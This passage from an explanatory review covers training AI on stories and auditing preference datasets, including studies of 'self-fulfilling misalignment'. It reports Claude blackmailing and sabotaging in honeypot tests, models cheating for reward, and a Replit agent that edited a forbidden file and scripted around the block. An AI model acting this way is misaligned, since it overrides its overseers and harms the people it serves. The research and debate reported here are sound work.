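In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021), Nahian, Frazier and colleagues used the comic-trained classifier to guide agents in three small text games. Crowd workers wrote three descriptions of each action, and the classifier classified whichever description came up. Two kinds of agent had their task reward multiplied by a number based on the classifier's output. A third kind learned from the task reward alone, but the classifier's output adjusted the agent's preferences each time it chose an action.

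In one game, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery. The researchers made the violent route shorter than the peaceful one, and an ordinary agent learned to take it. Two agents with altered rewards almost always took the peaceful route, while a third agent favoured it less consistently.

In another game, a post office clerk earns points for stamping forms and gives up the chance to earn some whenever it helps a customer or colleague. Only the third kind of agent helped much, and it earned about 40% of the best score. The formula may explain why the other two did not, since an action with no task reward still earns nothing after multiplication, however highly the classifier rates it. An employer might think that a clerk who gives up more than half the available points is helping too much. The researchers say developers can adjust how much the agent helps by scaling the classifier's output.

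The third game, set before a children's sports match, is harder to interpret. Two of the agents spent about 40% of their actions on what the paper counts as normative behaviour. But its definition covers any available action that the task didn't require and that didn't make the task fail, which, taken literally, includes annoying a teammate.

The classifier's scores are a further reason for caution. The table shows how confident it was, on average, that some of the actions were acceptable or unacceptable.

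| Action | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Persuade the robbers to surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 |
| Shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Beat the informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

By these scores, walking south was worse than beating an informant, and annoying teammates was nearly as good as helping them. The researchers note that crowd workers sometimes used charged language to describe neutral actions such as walking. The workers' wording also affected how the agent behaved. When the researchers trained one kind of agent separately on each of the three sets of descriptions, two sets produced a superhero that strongly preferred the peaceful actions, and the third produced one that mixed peaceful and violent actions.

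### What language models made unnecessary

Peng, Cui and colleagues (2023) used only one story in *Story Shaping*. Their method extracts simple facts from the story, such as "you drink coffee", and gives an agent extra reward when its actions make the same facts true. In a game whose goal is to get to work, an ordinary agent simply leaves the house, while an agent given a story about a typical morning also earns reward for having breakfast and a shower. ChatGPT can write the story, which can mention things that aren't in the game.

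The extracted facts leave out the order of events, because steps can often happen in any order and the agent can discover by practice which ones can't. This works for a morning routine but is riskier when the order determines whether the conduct is acceptable. For example, the facts that someone ate and paid describe both a restaurant diner, who eats first, and a grocery shopper, who should pay first.

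Language models now do much of this work. Quixote needed a crowd to write its stories, a program to merge them and a person to link events to actions. A current model can write a typical account of a pharmacy visit on request, and it can follow an instruction to buy the medicine without a reward for each step. It has usually learned from pretraining what people do in pharmacies. Getting a model to act on norms it can already describe is still difficult.

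Models have also taken over labelling. In the 2025 study of *Goofus & Gallant*, Nahian and colleagues wanted to know which principle, such as being responsible, each action upheld or broke. They first gave crowd workers a list of 27 principles and had three workers judge each of 400 examples, but agreement was only moderate (0.54 out of 1). The researchers found that people understood the principles differently and that one action could involve several. They then had GPT-4o choose two principles for each action. People who checked 100 of its answers accepted at least one principle in 93% of them and both in 61%.

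These figures do not show that GPT-4o understood the comic better than the crowd did. The reviewers saw the model's suggestions before giving their own view, and they only had to find one of the two acceptable, which is easier than picking the same principle from a list of 27. GPT-4o's labels are more uniform partly because they all come from one model. If people disagree because one sees an act as disrespectful and another as irresponsible, using a single labeller hides the disagreement.

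### Short situations judged by crowds

Another approach is to ask people to write or judge many brief situations. *Moral Stories* contains 12,000 seven-sentence narratives by crowd workers, with details including the situation, an action and its consequence. The writers state the norm, so a learner doesn't have to guess it. But the norms are often specific to one scenario, so the learner still has to work out how far each one applies. *Social Chemistry 101* has 292,000 situations, and *Scruples* has 32,000 real anecdotes from an online forum, along with readers' verdicts.

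Delphi is a model trained on several such collections, including *Moral Stories* and *Social Chemistry 101*, to give moral verdicts on everyday situations. Nahian and colleagues criticize it for giving verdicts without identifying the principles behind them, and because much of its data originally came from forums such as Reddit, whose users may have biased views.

The first criticism matters most when a verdict is wrong. If a model labels reading a partner's messages as fine, a user can't tell whether privacy played no part in the verdict or was outweighed by suspicion. A stated principle would give the user something to dispute, though the model might not have used that principle to reach its verdict.

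A deeper difficulty with learning ethics from a crowd is that the model predicts what the crowd would say, and users may take its prediction for moral advice. Nahian and colleagues describe a view from earlier work that something counts as ethical if a plurality of people judge it so. A model built on this view can predict what will offend people, and a robot that shares a street with them needs such predictions. But Gabriel's distinction between facts and values implies that making the prediction more accurate doesn't turn it into moral advice. It also matters which crowd's judgments the model predicts. A developer could reasonably treat the prediction as a warning that an action needs a second look, but should be slower to let it settle a contested question.

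### How stories distort

Most stories, like the news reports of bank robberies described earlier, focus on what is unusual. Riedl suggests that they can still teach norms, because a story about an unexpected obstacle implies what would normally have happened. A reader who learns that a waiter threw the soup, for example, can infer that waiters usually serve it. A learner can make this inference only if it recognises what the storyteller treats as surprising.

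Most plots also need conflict. *Plotto* rests on the theory that conflict arises when a purpose meets an obstacle. The calculation above implies that the crowd judged about three quarters of its events unacceptable, compared with only about 37% for the science fiction summaries. Neither figure is an estimate for fiction as a whole, because the researchers selected the events by hand and discarded those on which the crowd disagreed, which removed 38% of the *Plotto* events and 44% of the science fiction ones. They also asked whether the behaviour would be surprising in context, and surprising behaviour, such as giving a stranger a kidney, need not be wrong.

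Heroes often do the right thing by breaking rules, a difficulty that The Christian Science Monitor also raises. A learner may pick up the rule-breaking without the circumstances that excuse it. Someone who reads a whole novel knows that an officer disobeyed to save hostages, but Frazier and colleagues' classifier judges one sentence at a time, without that context. The labels can also be too lenient, because the researchers asked people to judge the science fiction events by the standards of the fictional universe. An act could therefore count as acceptable because the genre permits it.

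Stories may also punish wrongdoing more reliably than life does, though this surely varies by genre, and a developer would have to count the outcomes in their own collection to know. The effect depends on what the learner takes from the punishment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theft brings a gain of 10 and getting caught brings a loss of 50. If thieves in stories get caught 90% of the time, stealing is worth 10 − 0.9 × 50, or −35. If real thieves get caught 15% of the time, it is worth 10 − 0.15 × 50, or 2.5. A learner that avoided theft only because thieves get caught would start to steal once it knew the real odds, but one that avoided it because it harms the shopkeeper would have no such reason to change.

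Narrators can also mislead. A novelist may let a murderer tell the story charmingly and trust the reader to see through him. Supposedly factual accounts have the same problem, because an anecdote on a forum usually comes from one of the people in the dispute, and readers judge the dispute by that person's version. How often a language model treats such narrators as reliable is uncertain, and probably depends on how much of the surrounding text it processes.

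Finally, every collection of stories comes from particular people at a particular time. Frazier and colleagues say that their comic reflects Western, and specifically American, norms. They left out strips from before 1995 because social conventions had changed. They also had to remove openly racist or misogynistic plot events from *Plotto*, a book presented as a guide to good plots, which cut the collection from 1,462 events to 900. Much old fiction is out of copyright, so a developer who collects whatever is free may get an especially large amount of such material. A model trained on fiction about AI may also learn to behave like the machines in it.

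### Whether a villain teaches what not to do

One reply to these worries is that readers learn from villains what not to do. The example of Goofus partly supports this. About half of the comic's sentences describe bad conduct, and the classifier needed them to learn to tell good conduct from bad, but it learned this from labels that the researchers supplied. Frazier and colleagues observe that anyone who swapped the labels could use the same sentences to train a model with the opposite values.

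A novel conveys condemnation of a crime through its plot, narrator and other characters. A language model that learns to predict the whole text has to predict that condemnation as well as the crime, so it can learn both how a poisoner works and what people think of poisoners. This is a convincing reason to think a model can know norms from stories, but a less convincing reason to think it will follow them, because learning to predict the poisoner's next move also trains the model to produce it.

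In the earlier experiment by Baines and colleagues, a small share of demonstrations in which the assistant broke its charter was enough to make the trained model mostly stop following the charter. This shows that much may depend on whose conduct the model is learning. In those demonstrations, the assistant itself did the wrong thing and nobody condemned it. A story about a villain should be less of a risk if the villain is clearly someone else and the text makes the harm plain. The risk grows if developers cut books into short passages, because the crime and its condemnation may end up in different ones.

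To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same stories, but remove the condemnation from one set. They could then compare how the copies act when given a chance to do something like what the villain did, not just what they say about the villain.

*Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (2020) explored using the comic-trained classifier to change what a language model writes. Nahian and colleagues later reported that this reduced descriptions of unacceptable behaviour in GPT-2's output. But using the same classifier to filter all bad conduct out of training stories would also remove the scenes in which other characters object to the villain.

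### Choosing stories and checking what a model learned

The right stories depend on what a developer wants to teach. For ordinary conduct, asking many people for a typical account is better than collecting published fiction. Riedl also recommends children's books about common situations, such as a visit to the doctor. According to the National Academies, he has said that collections of stories on a single topic are hard to assemble but useful for teaching social conventions. Fiction is more useful for difficult choices, because it can follow a decision from motive to consequences. A developer who wants a model to serve people in several countries needs stories from each country, and people from each to say which conduct they would approve of.

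Labels should cover a whole scene and keep its parts separate. Nahian and colleagues found that their classifier had trouble with a sentence in which a boy says, "I think I broke your camera, Dad. I'm sorry". Breaking the camera was bad and owning up was good, so a single label would be wrong about one of them. A more useful record would say who did what, whether the story presents it as right or wrong and why, and whether the labellers agree. It would also give the story's date and place, so that someone can later remove outdated conventions. More description does not always help, though. When the same researchers added a description of each picture to the text, their classifier became no better at identifying the principle involved.

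Contrasting versions of one scene, as in *Goofus & Gallant*, help to isolate the conduct that matters. A developer can keep the setting, characters and style the same and change only whether a customer pays. If the examples of good and bad behaviour come from different books, a model can learn to recognise the author rather than the behaviour.

The experiments above also suggest several checks on the result:

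- Describe the same action in several ways. If a model's verdict on shooting a robber changes with the phrasing, it has not learned a stable norm.
- Compare its accuracy on new kinds of text with that of always guessing the more common label.
- Remove the reward or instruction for one acceptable step, such as paying, and see whether the model looks for another honest way to finish or takes the shortcut.
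- Change the consequences. A model that returns a lost wallet when the owner is watching should also return it when nobody is.

The last two checks must give the model real actions to choose from, because a model that can say what Gallant would do may still act like Goofus when that finishes the job faster.

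## Handling stories and other text about AI

Text about AI needs separate treatment because developers ask nearly every chatbot to be an AI assistant, but seldom ask one to be the poisoner from a crime novel in its training text. When a chatbot predicts how an AI assistant would respond, it may draw on everything its training text associates with AIs, including films in which a computer kills the crew to avoid being switched off.

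If much of the text about AI that a model is trained on shows AIs deceiving people and resisting control, the model may do the same, and warnings about the danger would help cause it. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*, after a 2025 essay by Alexander Turner of Google DeepMind. Turner has said the idea is still "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

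### The objection that later training matters more

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI develops goals that conflict with its developers' specification. Some readers worry that such writing could cause what it describes. The group, which has a stake in the question, replies that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values. Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator. It also seems to share an interest in animal rights with people at Anthropic, although most internet writers care less about the subject and most fictional robots have other interests.

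The group also expects training on hard problems to produce bad behaviour even without the influence of stories. Its example is an AI agent at Replit, a coding company, that was told not to edit a certain file. The agent edited it anyway, and when Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate script to get around the block. Rewarding a system for finishing tasks could teach it this kind of persistence.

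Some experimental evidence supports the group's view. In a 2025 study the group discusses, Anthropic trained one copy of Claude on invented documents about how Claude often cheats to earn reward, and another on documents about how it never does. The first copy cheated more. But every kind of post-training that addressed the model's behaviour, not just the format of its answers, sharply reduced the cheating.

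Both sides could be right about different situations. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that Claude falls back on what it learned in pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. If so, text about AI would have little effect on how a model behaves in ordinary conversations, and more effect when the model is running a company's email and discovers that it is about to be replaced.

### Four models with different text about AI

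Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the hypothesis by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each model learned from 500 billion tokens of web text and then went through *midtraining*, a shorter stage with 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. The four main models differed in the text about AI they learned from. One learned from unfiltered web text, and a second from web text with most of the material about AI removed. The other two learned from the unfiltered text plus added documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behave badly for one model and well for the other.

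The test has 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from essays, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. For 2,671 of them, the researchers also had models write documents about AIs in similar situations, with roughly 2,800 good examples and 2,800 bad ones per question. The other 1,503 questions, which are based on the textbook, have no such documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

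| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples helped about as much on questions that had no matching documents, so the model didn't just memorise answers. The generalisation is modest, though, because both sets of questions have the same format and author and cover subjects such as deception and seeking power.

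The simplest explanation, that a model reproduces the proportions in its text, fits only part of the experiment's results. Suppose the web text contains 1,000 passages in which an AI faces a choice like these, and the AI chooses badly in 450 of them, or 45%. Adding 4,000 good examples would lower the share of bad choices to 450 in 5,000, or 9%, which matches the experiment. Adding 4,000 bad examples would raise it to 4,450 in 5,000, or 89%, but the real model reached only 51%.

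One possible reason is that the documents often present the bad choice as a problem. For example, OpenAI reproduces the start of a news feature about an AI monitor that keeps quiet about a security flaw, and the feature is introduced as a discussion of the lessons for safer design. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because bad examples had a much larger effect when the researchers added them late in training.

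The figures near 50% are also hard to interpret. Each question had two options and the researchers showed it in both orders, so a model that guesses will score 50%, as will one that always picks the first option. The model with bad examples is therefore hard to distinguish from one that guesses. The baseline model favoured one position most strongly, which would pull its score towards 50%, but this probably explains only a little of its gap from the filtered model. For most wordings, the models picked the first option between 40 and 60% of the time. A model would reach 60% if it always picked the first option on a fifth of the questions and showed no preference for either position on the rest. If it chose badly on 31% of the rest, its overall rate of bad choices would be only about 35%.

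### What remained after post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same post-training: about two million example conversations, then training on preferences. They also trained versions with the added documents only in midtraining, or only in a short extra stage at the end. The table covers the questions with matching documents, and the later figures are for models told they are AI assistants.

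| Added documents | When | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45% | 41% |
| None, and AI text filtered out | – | 31% | 31% |
| Bad examples | Throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad examples | Midtraining only | 67% | 47% |
| Bad examples | At the very end | 74% | 48% |
| Good examples | Throughout | 9% | 12% |
| Good examples | Midtraining only | 6% | 20% |
| Good examples | At the very end | 1% | 14% |

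The benefit of good examples mostly lasted. An instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless lowered most of the rates further, to 34% for the baseline and 9% for the model with good examples throughout.

Unexpectedly, the model with bad examples throughout ended at 27%, well below the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may be easier to train out of bad behaviour if it has learned early what that behaviour looks like. But they also report that their baseline came from an earlier project and that the models with documents throughout saw their web text in a different order, which are reasons to be cautious about this explanation. They could afford only one training run per model, so they can't tell how much of any difference is due to chance.

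The models with late additions make a cleaner comparison because they started from the same pretrained model as the baseline. Bad examples made their behaviour worse. On questions without matching documents, the rate rose from 40% to between 60 and 68% before post-training. Afterwards it was still 2 to 10 points above the baseline, depending on the model's standing instructions. This is better evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment than the much-quoted rise from 45 to 51%. However, it concerns documents concentrated near the end of training, and most stories about AI are scattered through a vast amount of other text.

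Good post-training, or a more capable model, may achieve as much as good examples do. Tice and colleagues also tested OLMo 3, an open model of similar size that received much the same post-training plus reinforcement learning. It chose the misaligned action 14% of the time without any of their documents. Developers can therefore get a low score on these questions by other means, but this result doesn't show what made the difference, because OLMo 3 differs from their models in many other ways and scores far higher on maths.

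The effect of the good examples survived further training on multiple-choice questions and Python code, but the examples did not protect against *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful answer makes a model misbehave much more widely. All four main models misbehaved in this way after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports.

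### The same documents in a model trained to reason

The models in that experiment were too weak to use tools or work through long problems. OpenAI tried the documents on a stronger model, about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. After ordinary pretraining, one copy was trained on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good examples and another on the same amount of bad ones. A third copy skipped this step. All three were then trained on maths, coding and other reasoning problems. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden or strengthened the documents' effect.

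On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copy with the good examples did best and the copy with the bad ones did worst, as expected. Compared with the original experiment, the gaps were smaller and all three copies chose the aligned action much more often. The gap was smaller still on the questions based on the textbook.

The copies did not rank in the same order on more realistic tests. Across seven conversational tests, the copy with good examples and the copy with bad examples mostly scored about the same. The copy with good examples did better on a blackmail scenario, but the one with bad examples did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Average scores did not differ significantly on tests of autonomous work, which included coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating.

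More surprisingly, both copies given documents matched or beat the third copy on every conversation test. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make misbehaviour more salient to the model and so help it learn good behaviour later. But the third copy received no extra text, so perhaps other documents would have had a similar effect. Training a fourth copy on the same amount of text about an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would help to separate these explanations.

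The two studies agree on questions close to the documents, but OpenAI's results don't support the hope that the benefit extends much further. These results don't refute the earlier study, which never tested models on realistic work. OpenAI also used a modest amount of text, added it only after pretraining, and didn't combine it with safety training. A developer who wants a well-behaved agent should still take the negative result more seriously, because OpenAI's tests are closer to what an agent does.

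### Stories and documents about Claude

Kutasov and colleagues had more success with a different kind of document. They took a model that had only been pretrained, trained it on the documents, and then used a small set of ordinary conversations to turn it into a chatbot. In one experiment, a model wrote fictional stories about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution. Training on fourteen million tokens of these stories significantly reduced the misalignment rate on the honeypot tests described earlier, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations.

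The researchers also made documents that discuss the constitution and Claude's character directly. A large set of these documents, combined with stories, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, they added about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the existing documents. This reduced the rates of blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, so a rate of 30%, for example, would fall to between 10% and 23%.

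Many of the 12,000 stories are about ordinary difficult conversations. They narrate the AI's thoughts as it sets a boundary, deals with its own mistakes or stays calm when a user is upset. Kutasov and colleagues wanted the stories to convey the reasons for a decision as well as the decision, and narration makes this easy. They suspect that the emphasis on psychological health matters, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work. Since the comparison models had none of the new stories, the experiment also can't show whether the characters had to be AIs or whether stories about kind people would have worked as well.

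Tice and colleagues rewrote thousands of out-of-copyright stories to include a kindly AI, such as a steadfast companion for Huckleberry Finn, and used about 880 million tokens of them in midtraining. These stories reduced misaligned choices much less than documents about specific high-stakes situations did. Most of a novel's words are about scenery, plot and other characters, while the documents about high-stakes situations closely resembled the test. A developer who wants to use fiction should probably commission stories about an AI making decisions rather than add an AI to stories about something else.

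Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether format matters by turning documents about the constitution into conversations in which a user asks Claude about its values. The documents taught the facts better than the conversations did, but were only slightly better on open-ended questions. Models that recalled the constitution more accurately also tended to blackmail less, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the models had absorbed it to some extent and hadn't just memorised it. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a larger set of documents could improve both recall and behaviour without one causing the other.

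These gains lasted through reinforcement learning, while the effects in OpenAI's experiment mostly faded. The difference in later training, noted earlier, may not be the only reason. The documents also differed. Anthropic's named and described the character the model was about to play, while Tice and colleagues' described many different AIs.

### Whether science fiction taught Claude to blackmail

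News reports in May 2026 drew a simple conclusion from Anthropic's work. Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, reported that Anthropic believed fictional stories online had caused the behaviour. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) likewise reported that the company had traced it to science fiction.

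Anthropic's own statements were more cautious and differed from each other. In a post on X, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company wrote that it believed the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", a description that covers essays, news and safety research as well as fiction. The technical post by Kutasov and colleagues names science fiction, but says only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs there. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes both statements under a headline that mentions only science fiction.

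The most direct evidence for Anthropic's view comes from changing the AI's name. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the model treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story, and that its safety training applies less when it is playing somebody else. The result fits this account, but it shows only that the safety training was partly tied to the name, not where the underlying behaviour came from. The model also still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude.

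The success of the positive stories doesn't prove that science fiction caused the blackmail either, because a remedy can work without addressing the original cause. Driving lessons may reduce accidents on a road even if a missing sign is causing them. To show that it did, Anthropic would have to train a model without science fiction and see whether the blackmail stopped.

Tice and colleagues' filter comes closest to such a test, but it removed AI discussion of all kinds. It discarded any document that mentioned a large language model, an AI company or HAL 9000, and any that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". Technical terms such as "machine learning" were among the most common triggers. The added documents also mixed science fiction and film plots with research papers, news and textbook chapters. As a result, neither the comparison using filtered data nor the one using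 added documents can isolate the effect of fiction.

In OpenAI's experiment, the copy trained on documents about misbehaving AIs did at least as well on the blackmail test as the copy that skipped them. This counts against the popular claim that reading about bad AIs is enough to teach blackmail. However, the documents weren't mainly about blackmail, and all the copies had already learned from ordinary web text, which contains plenty of science fiction.

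The blackmail could also have other sources. Human characters in thrillers blackmail one another, and the test gives the model a threat, a secret and a deadline, so a model could continue the plot without having learned anything about AIs. Rewards for completing tasks might also have contributed. Anthropic doubts this, partly because misbehaviour fell during its reinforcement learning experiments. But those experiments aimed to make the model harmless, so they provide little evidence about the effects of rewarding a model for completing tasks.

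Text about AI probably contributed to Claude's blackmail, but the share due to science fiction is unknown. Researchers could estimate it by training one model without fiction about AI, one without non-fiction about AI, one without either and one with both. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000, so a small version of this experiment is affordable. It would have to rely on multiple-choice questions, though, and would need several runs of each model.

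### Filtering, labelling, adding or leaving alone

A developer who wants to reduce the influence of text about AI can filter it out, but filters also remove a lot of harmless material. Tice and colleagues designed theirs to miss as little as possible, and it flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including a report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI. Its list of forbidden words included "transformer", which presumably also matches articles about electrical equipment. The model trained on the filtered data scored only a point lower on average across seven tests of ability, but those tests weren't designed to measure what a model knows about AI. A model that knows little about how AIs go wrong will be less useful to people trying to prevent those failures.

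Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, and it adds little if the developer plans to add good examples anyway. After post-training, models trained on good examples throughout chose the misaligned action 12% of the time without filtering and 11% with it. Filtering makes more sense for a few kinds of document. Tice and colleagues mention detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model detect when it is being watched.

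Labelling keeps the text but changes its context. For example, a developer could add a note before a story saying that it is fiction and that its AI is not the one in training. OpenAI cites earlier research in which undesirable text was useful after researchers paraphrased or marked it. In their closest experiment to labelling, Tice and colleagues invented a word for a virtuous character and used it in 28,872 stories. A model told that it was this character chose the misaligned action less often than the baseline model did. But the researchers had also filtered text about AI out of that model's training data, which may explain some of the improvement. Labelling requires software that can find the relevant text. Its benefit for ordinary text about AI is also untested, because researchers didn't label such text in any of these experiments.

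Adding good examples is the best-supported approach and is fairly cheap. Tice and colleagues generated about a billion tokens for $500, and adding half a billion at the very end of training gave most of the benefit. The models with good examples scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across the seven tests of ability. The loss was largest when the examples appeared throughout training, which lowered the score on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 66% to 55%. Each model was trained only once, so some of this may be chance.

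A less obvious drawback is that a model trained on these documents picks up the standards of behaviour of the model that wrote them, so people need to check a sample, as with demonstrations. There is no settled method, but most developers should try training on such documents first. The stories and documents should cover situations that differ from those in the test, and the test should give the model real tools.

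Leaving the text alone doesn't reduce the model's training data or ability. It is reasonable for a developer with broad post-training that covers autonomous work as well as conversation. OLMo 3's low score suggests that a model trained this way can do well on simple questions. The risk is that the developer won't know which situations the post-training failed to cover until the model encounters one.

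None of these options requires people to stop writing about dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project points out that one more story makes little difference, and that if such text turns out to matter, developers can clean their data far more easily than they can persuade everyone to stop writing it. The group also reports one expert's view that research papers about a named model are a greater concern than writing about AIs in general, because a later model might identify with the one described. A developer can find most of those papers by searching for the model's name, so they are a good place to try out labels.

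## Auditing a dataset before training

A developer can filter or label a text only after somebody has found it. An *audit* is a systematic review of what a dataset contains and, if it records choices, what people preferred. Auditors look for what those choices have in common, whereas checks on raters' consistency show whether people stand by them. Acting on an audit takes the least work before training, when the developer can still rewrite prompts, collect different answers or remove bad material without retraining a model.

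### The steps of an audit

Suppose a developer suspects that the raters in a preference dataset dislike refusals.

1. State a question that the data can answer. "What values does this dataset contain?" is too vague. "When one answer refuses and the other complies, how often do raters choose the refusal?" has a number for an answer.
2. Draw a random sample. With 400 items, an auditor can estimate a share of 10% to within about three points either way. The same sample would include only about 12 examples of something that makes up 3% of the data, so rare material needs a larger one.
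3. Choose categories and define them, including the borderline cases. For example, the definition should settle whether a stern warning followed by full instructions counts as a refusal.
4. Have at least two people label the same items separately, without seeing which answer the raters chose. Report their agreement with a measure that allows for chance. If two people each label a random 3% of answers as refusals, they will still agree on 94% of the answers.
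5. Train a classifier on these labels and run it on the rest of the dataset. Keep some hand-labelled items out of its training to measure its errors.
6. Correct the classifier's count for those errors.
7. Compare the preferred and rejected answers within each pair.

For the sixth step, let *s* be the share of true cases that the classifier finds, *f* the share of other items that it wrongly flags, and *q* the share of the whole dataset that it flags. The true share *p* is then

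$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose the classifier finds 80% of refusals, wrongly flags 5% of other answers and flags 10% of the dataset in total. The true share of refusals is (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or about 6.7%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 67 are refusals. The classifier finds 53 of them and wrongly flags 47 other answers, so nearly half its flags are wrong even though it classifies 94% of answers correctly.

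When a category is rare, the result depends heavily on the false positive rate, *f*. If the auditor measured an *f* of 5% on 500 answers that weren't refusals, the real rate could plausibly be from 3 to 7%, which would put the true share of refusals between about 4 and 9%. The auditor also has to measure the errors on the same kind of text as the dataset, because a classifier that works well on chat may do worse on essays.

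The same errors can hide a preference in the seventh step. Suppose refusals win only 20% of the time, 47% of the flags are wrong, and wrongly flagged answers win half the time. Flagged answers will then win 34% of the time (0.53 × 0.2 + 0.47 × 0.5), so raters' dislike of refusals will look much weaker than it is.

### Counting values with a fixed list

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) carried out most of these steps on three datasets. To get their categories, they searched nine journals in philosophy and related fields for the phrase "human value" and grouped the themes of the papers they found. This produced seven values: information seeking, wisdom and knowledge, duty and accountability, civility and tolerance, empathy and helpfulness, well-being and peace, and justice and rights. Information seeking means wanting facts for immediate use, while wisdom and knowledge means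 wanting to understand something more deeply.

Five researchers labelled 6,501 items from HH. On the 200 items that all five labelled, their agreement was high, at 0.85 out of 1. But the "justice and rights" category made up only 3.1% of the full sample, so the 200 items probably included about six examples of it. The score is therefore weak evidence that the researchers agreed on what belongs in that category.

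They then trained a classifier, which was about 80% accurate. It did best on justice and worst on empathy and well-being. People checked 500 of its classifications and judged 84% to be correct. The researchers ran it on HH, on OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons and on Alpaca GPT-4, a set of instructions with answers written by GPT-4. The table gives the classifier's counts, uncorrected for its errors.

| Value | HH, chosen | HH, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
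|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Wisdom and knowledge came first in all three datasets, and justice and rights came last. The ranking is probably right because the gaps are large, but the small percentages are less reliable. In HH, the classifier assigned 1.76% of items to justice, while people assigned 3.1% of the sample they labelled by hand. Either the classifier misses many cases or that sample wasn't typical.

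### Whether the counts show what a model will learn

Each label in *Value Imprint* covers a request and its answer together, so it often describes what the user wanted rather than how the assistant behaved. In one item, a user asks which branch of the military has the most personnel, and the assistant replies that the United States military does. The researchers classed this as wisdom and knowledge, although the reply doesn't answer the question. In another, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the answer the rater chose goes along with the request. Obi and colleagues rightly present this item as a reason to audit datasets, but they count it under civility and tolerance, along with answers that refuse racist requests.

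The HH counts are also almost no evidence of what raters preferred. The percentages for chosen and rejected answers are nearly the same, but the method could hardly have detected a preference for these values if raters had one. The two texts in an HH pair are identical up to the last reply, and the researchers set their classifier to read at most 128 tokens, or roughly 95 words. If it read from the start of each text, as such classifiers usually do, it often never reached that reply. For WebGPT, the researchers classified only the first of the two answers in each pair, so they couldn't compare them.

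The size of a category affects coverage. Obi and colleagues argue that a dataset with very few examples about justice can't include the variety of situations where justice matters. That seems right, though a small category can still teach a clear lesson. In HH, 1.76% of the pairs is about 3,000, which could be enough for a reward model to learn a consistent preference if the raters had one. Counts are more informative for demonstration datasets such as Alpaca GPT-4, because a model that imitates its training data learns from every answer.

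### Finding categories in the data

An auditor who starts with a fixed list can find only what is on it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-step method that starts instead from how the two answers in each pair differ.

First, a program converts each answer into an *embedding*, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. The researchers then train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that reconstructs these differences from 32 features, using about four for each pair. Because the network uses so few features at a time, each one tends to represent a single recognisable difference, such as whether an answer uses emojis.

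Second, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers. To test the description, another model reads 300 other pairs and judges which answer in each pair fits it better. The researchers keep the description only if these judgements correlate with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass.

Third, the researchers test whether each feature predicts which answer people chose:

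$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \alpha + \beta z + \gamma(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

Here *z* is the value of the feature for the pair, β is how strongly the feature predicts the choice, and ℓ is length. The last term is the length correction described earlier.

The first two steps identify the *measurable preferences*, the differences that raters can judge from the dataset. The third identifies the *expressed preferences*, the differences that predict their choices. In the earlier example, a preference for religious comfort isn't measurable because the religious rater sees only secular answers.

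PRISM and Community Alignment illustrate the distinction. Both asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers differ mainly in tone, style and whether the model engages with the question. A single model, instructed to express diverse values, wrote Community Alignment's answers, which differ more in content, such as whether they are optimistic or critical. A developer can check how the answers differ before paying any raters, because the first two steps don't use anyone's choices.

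### What raters preferred in seven datasets

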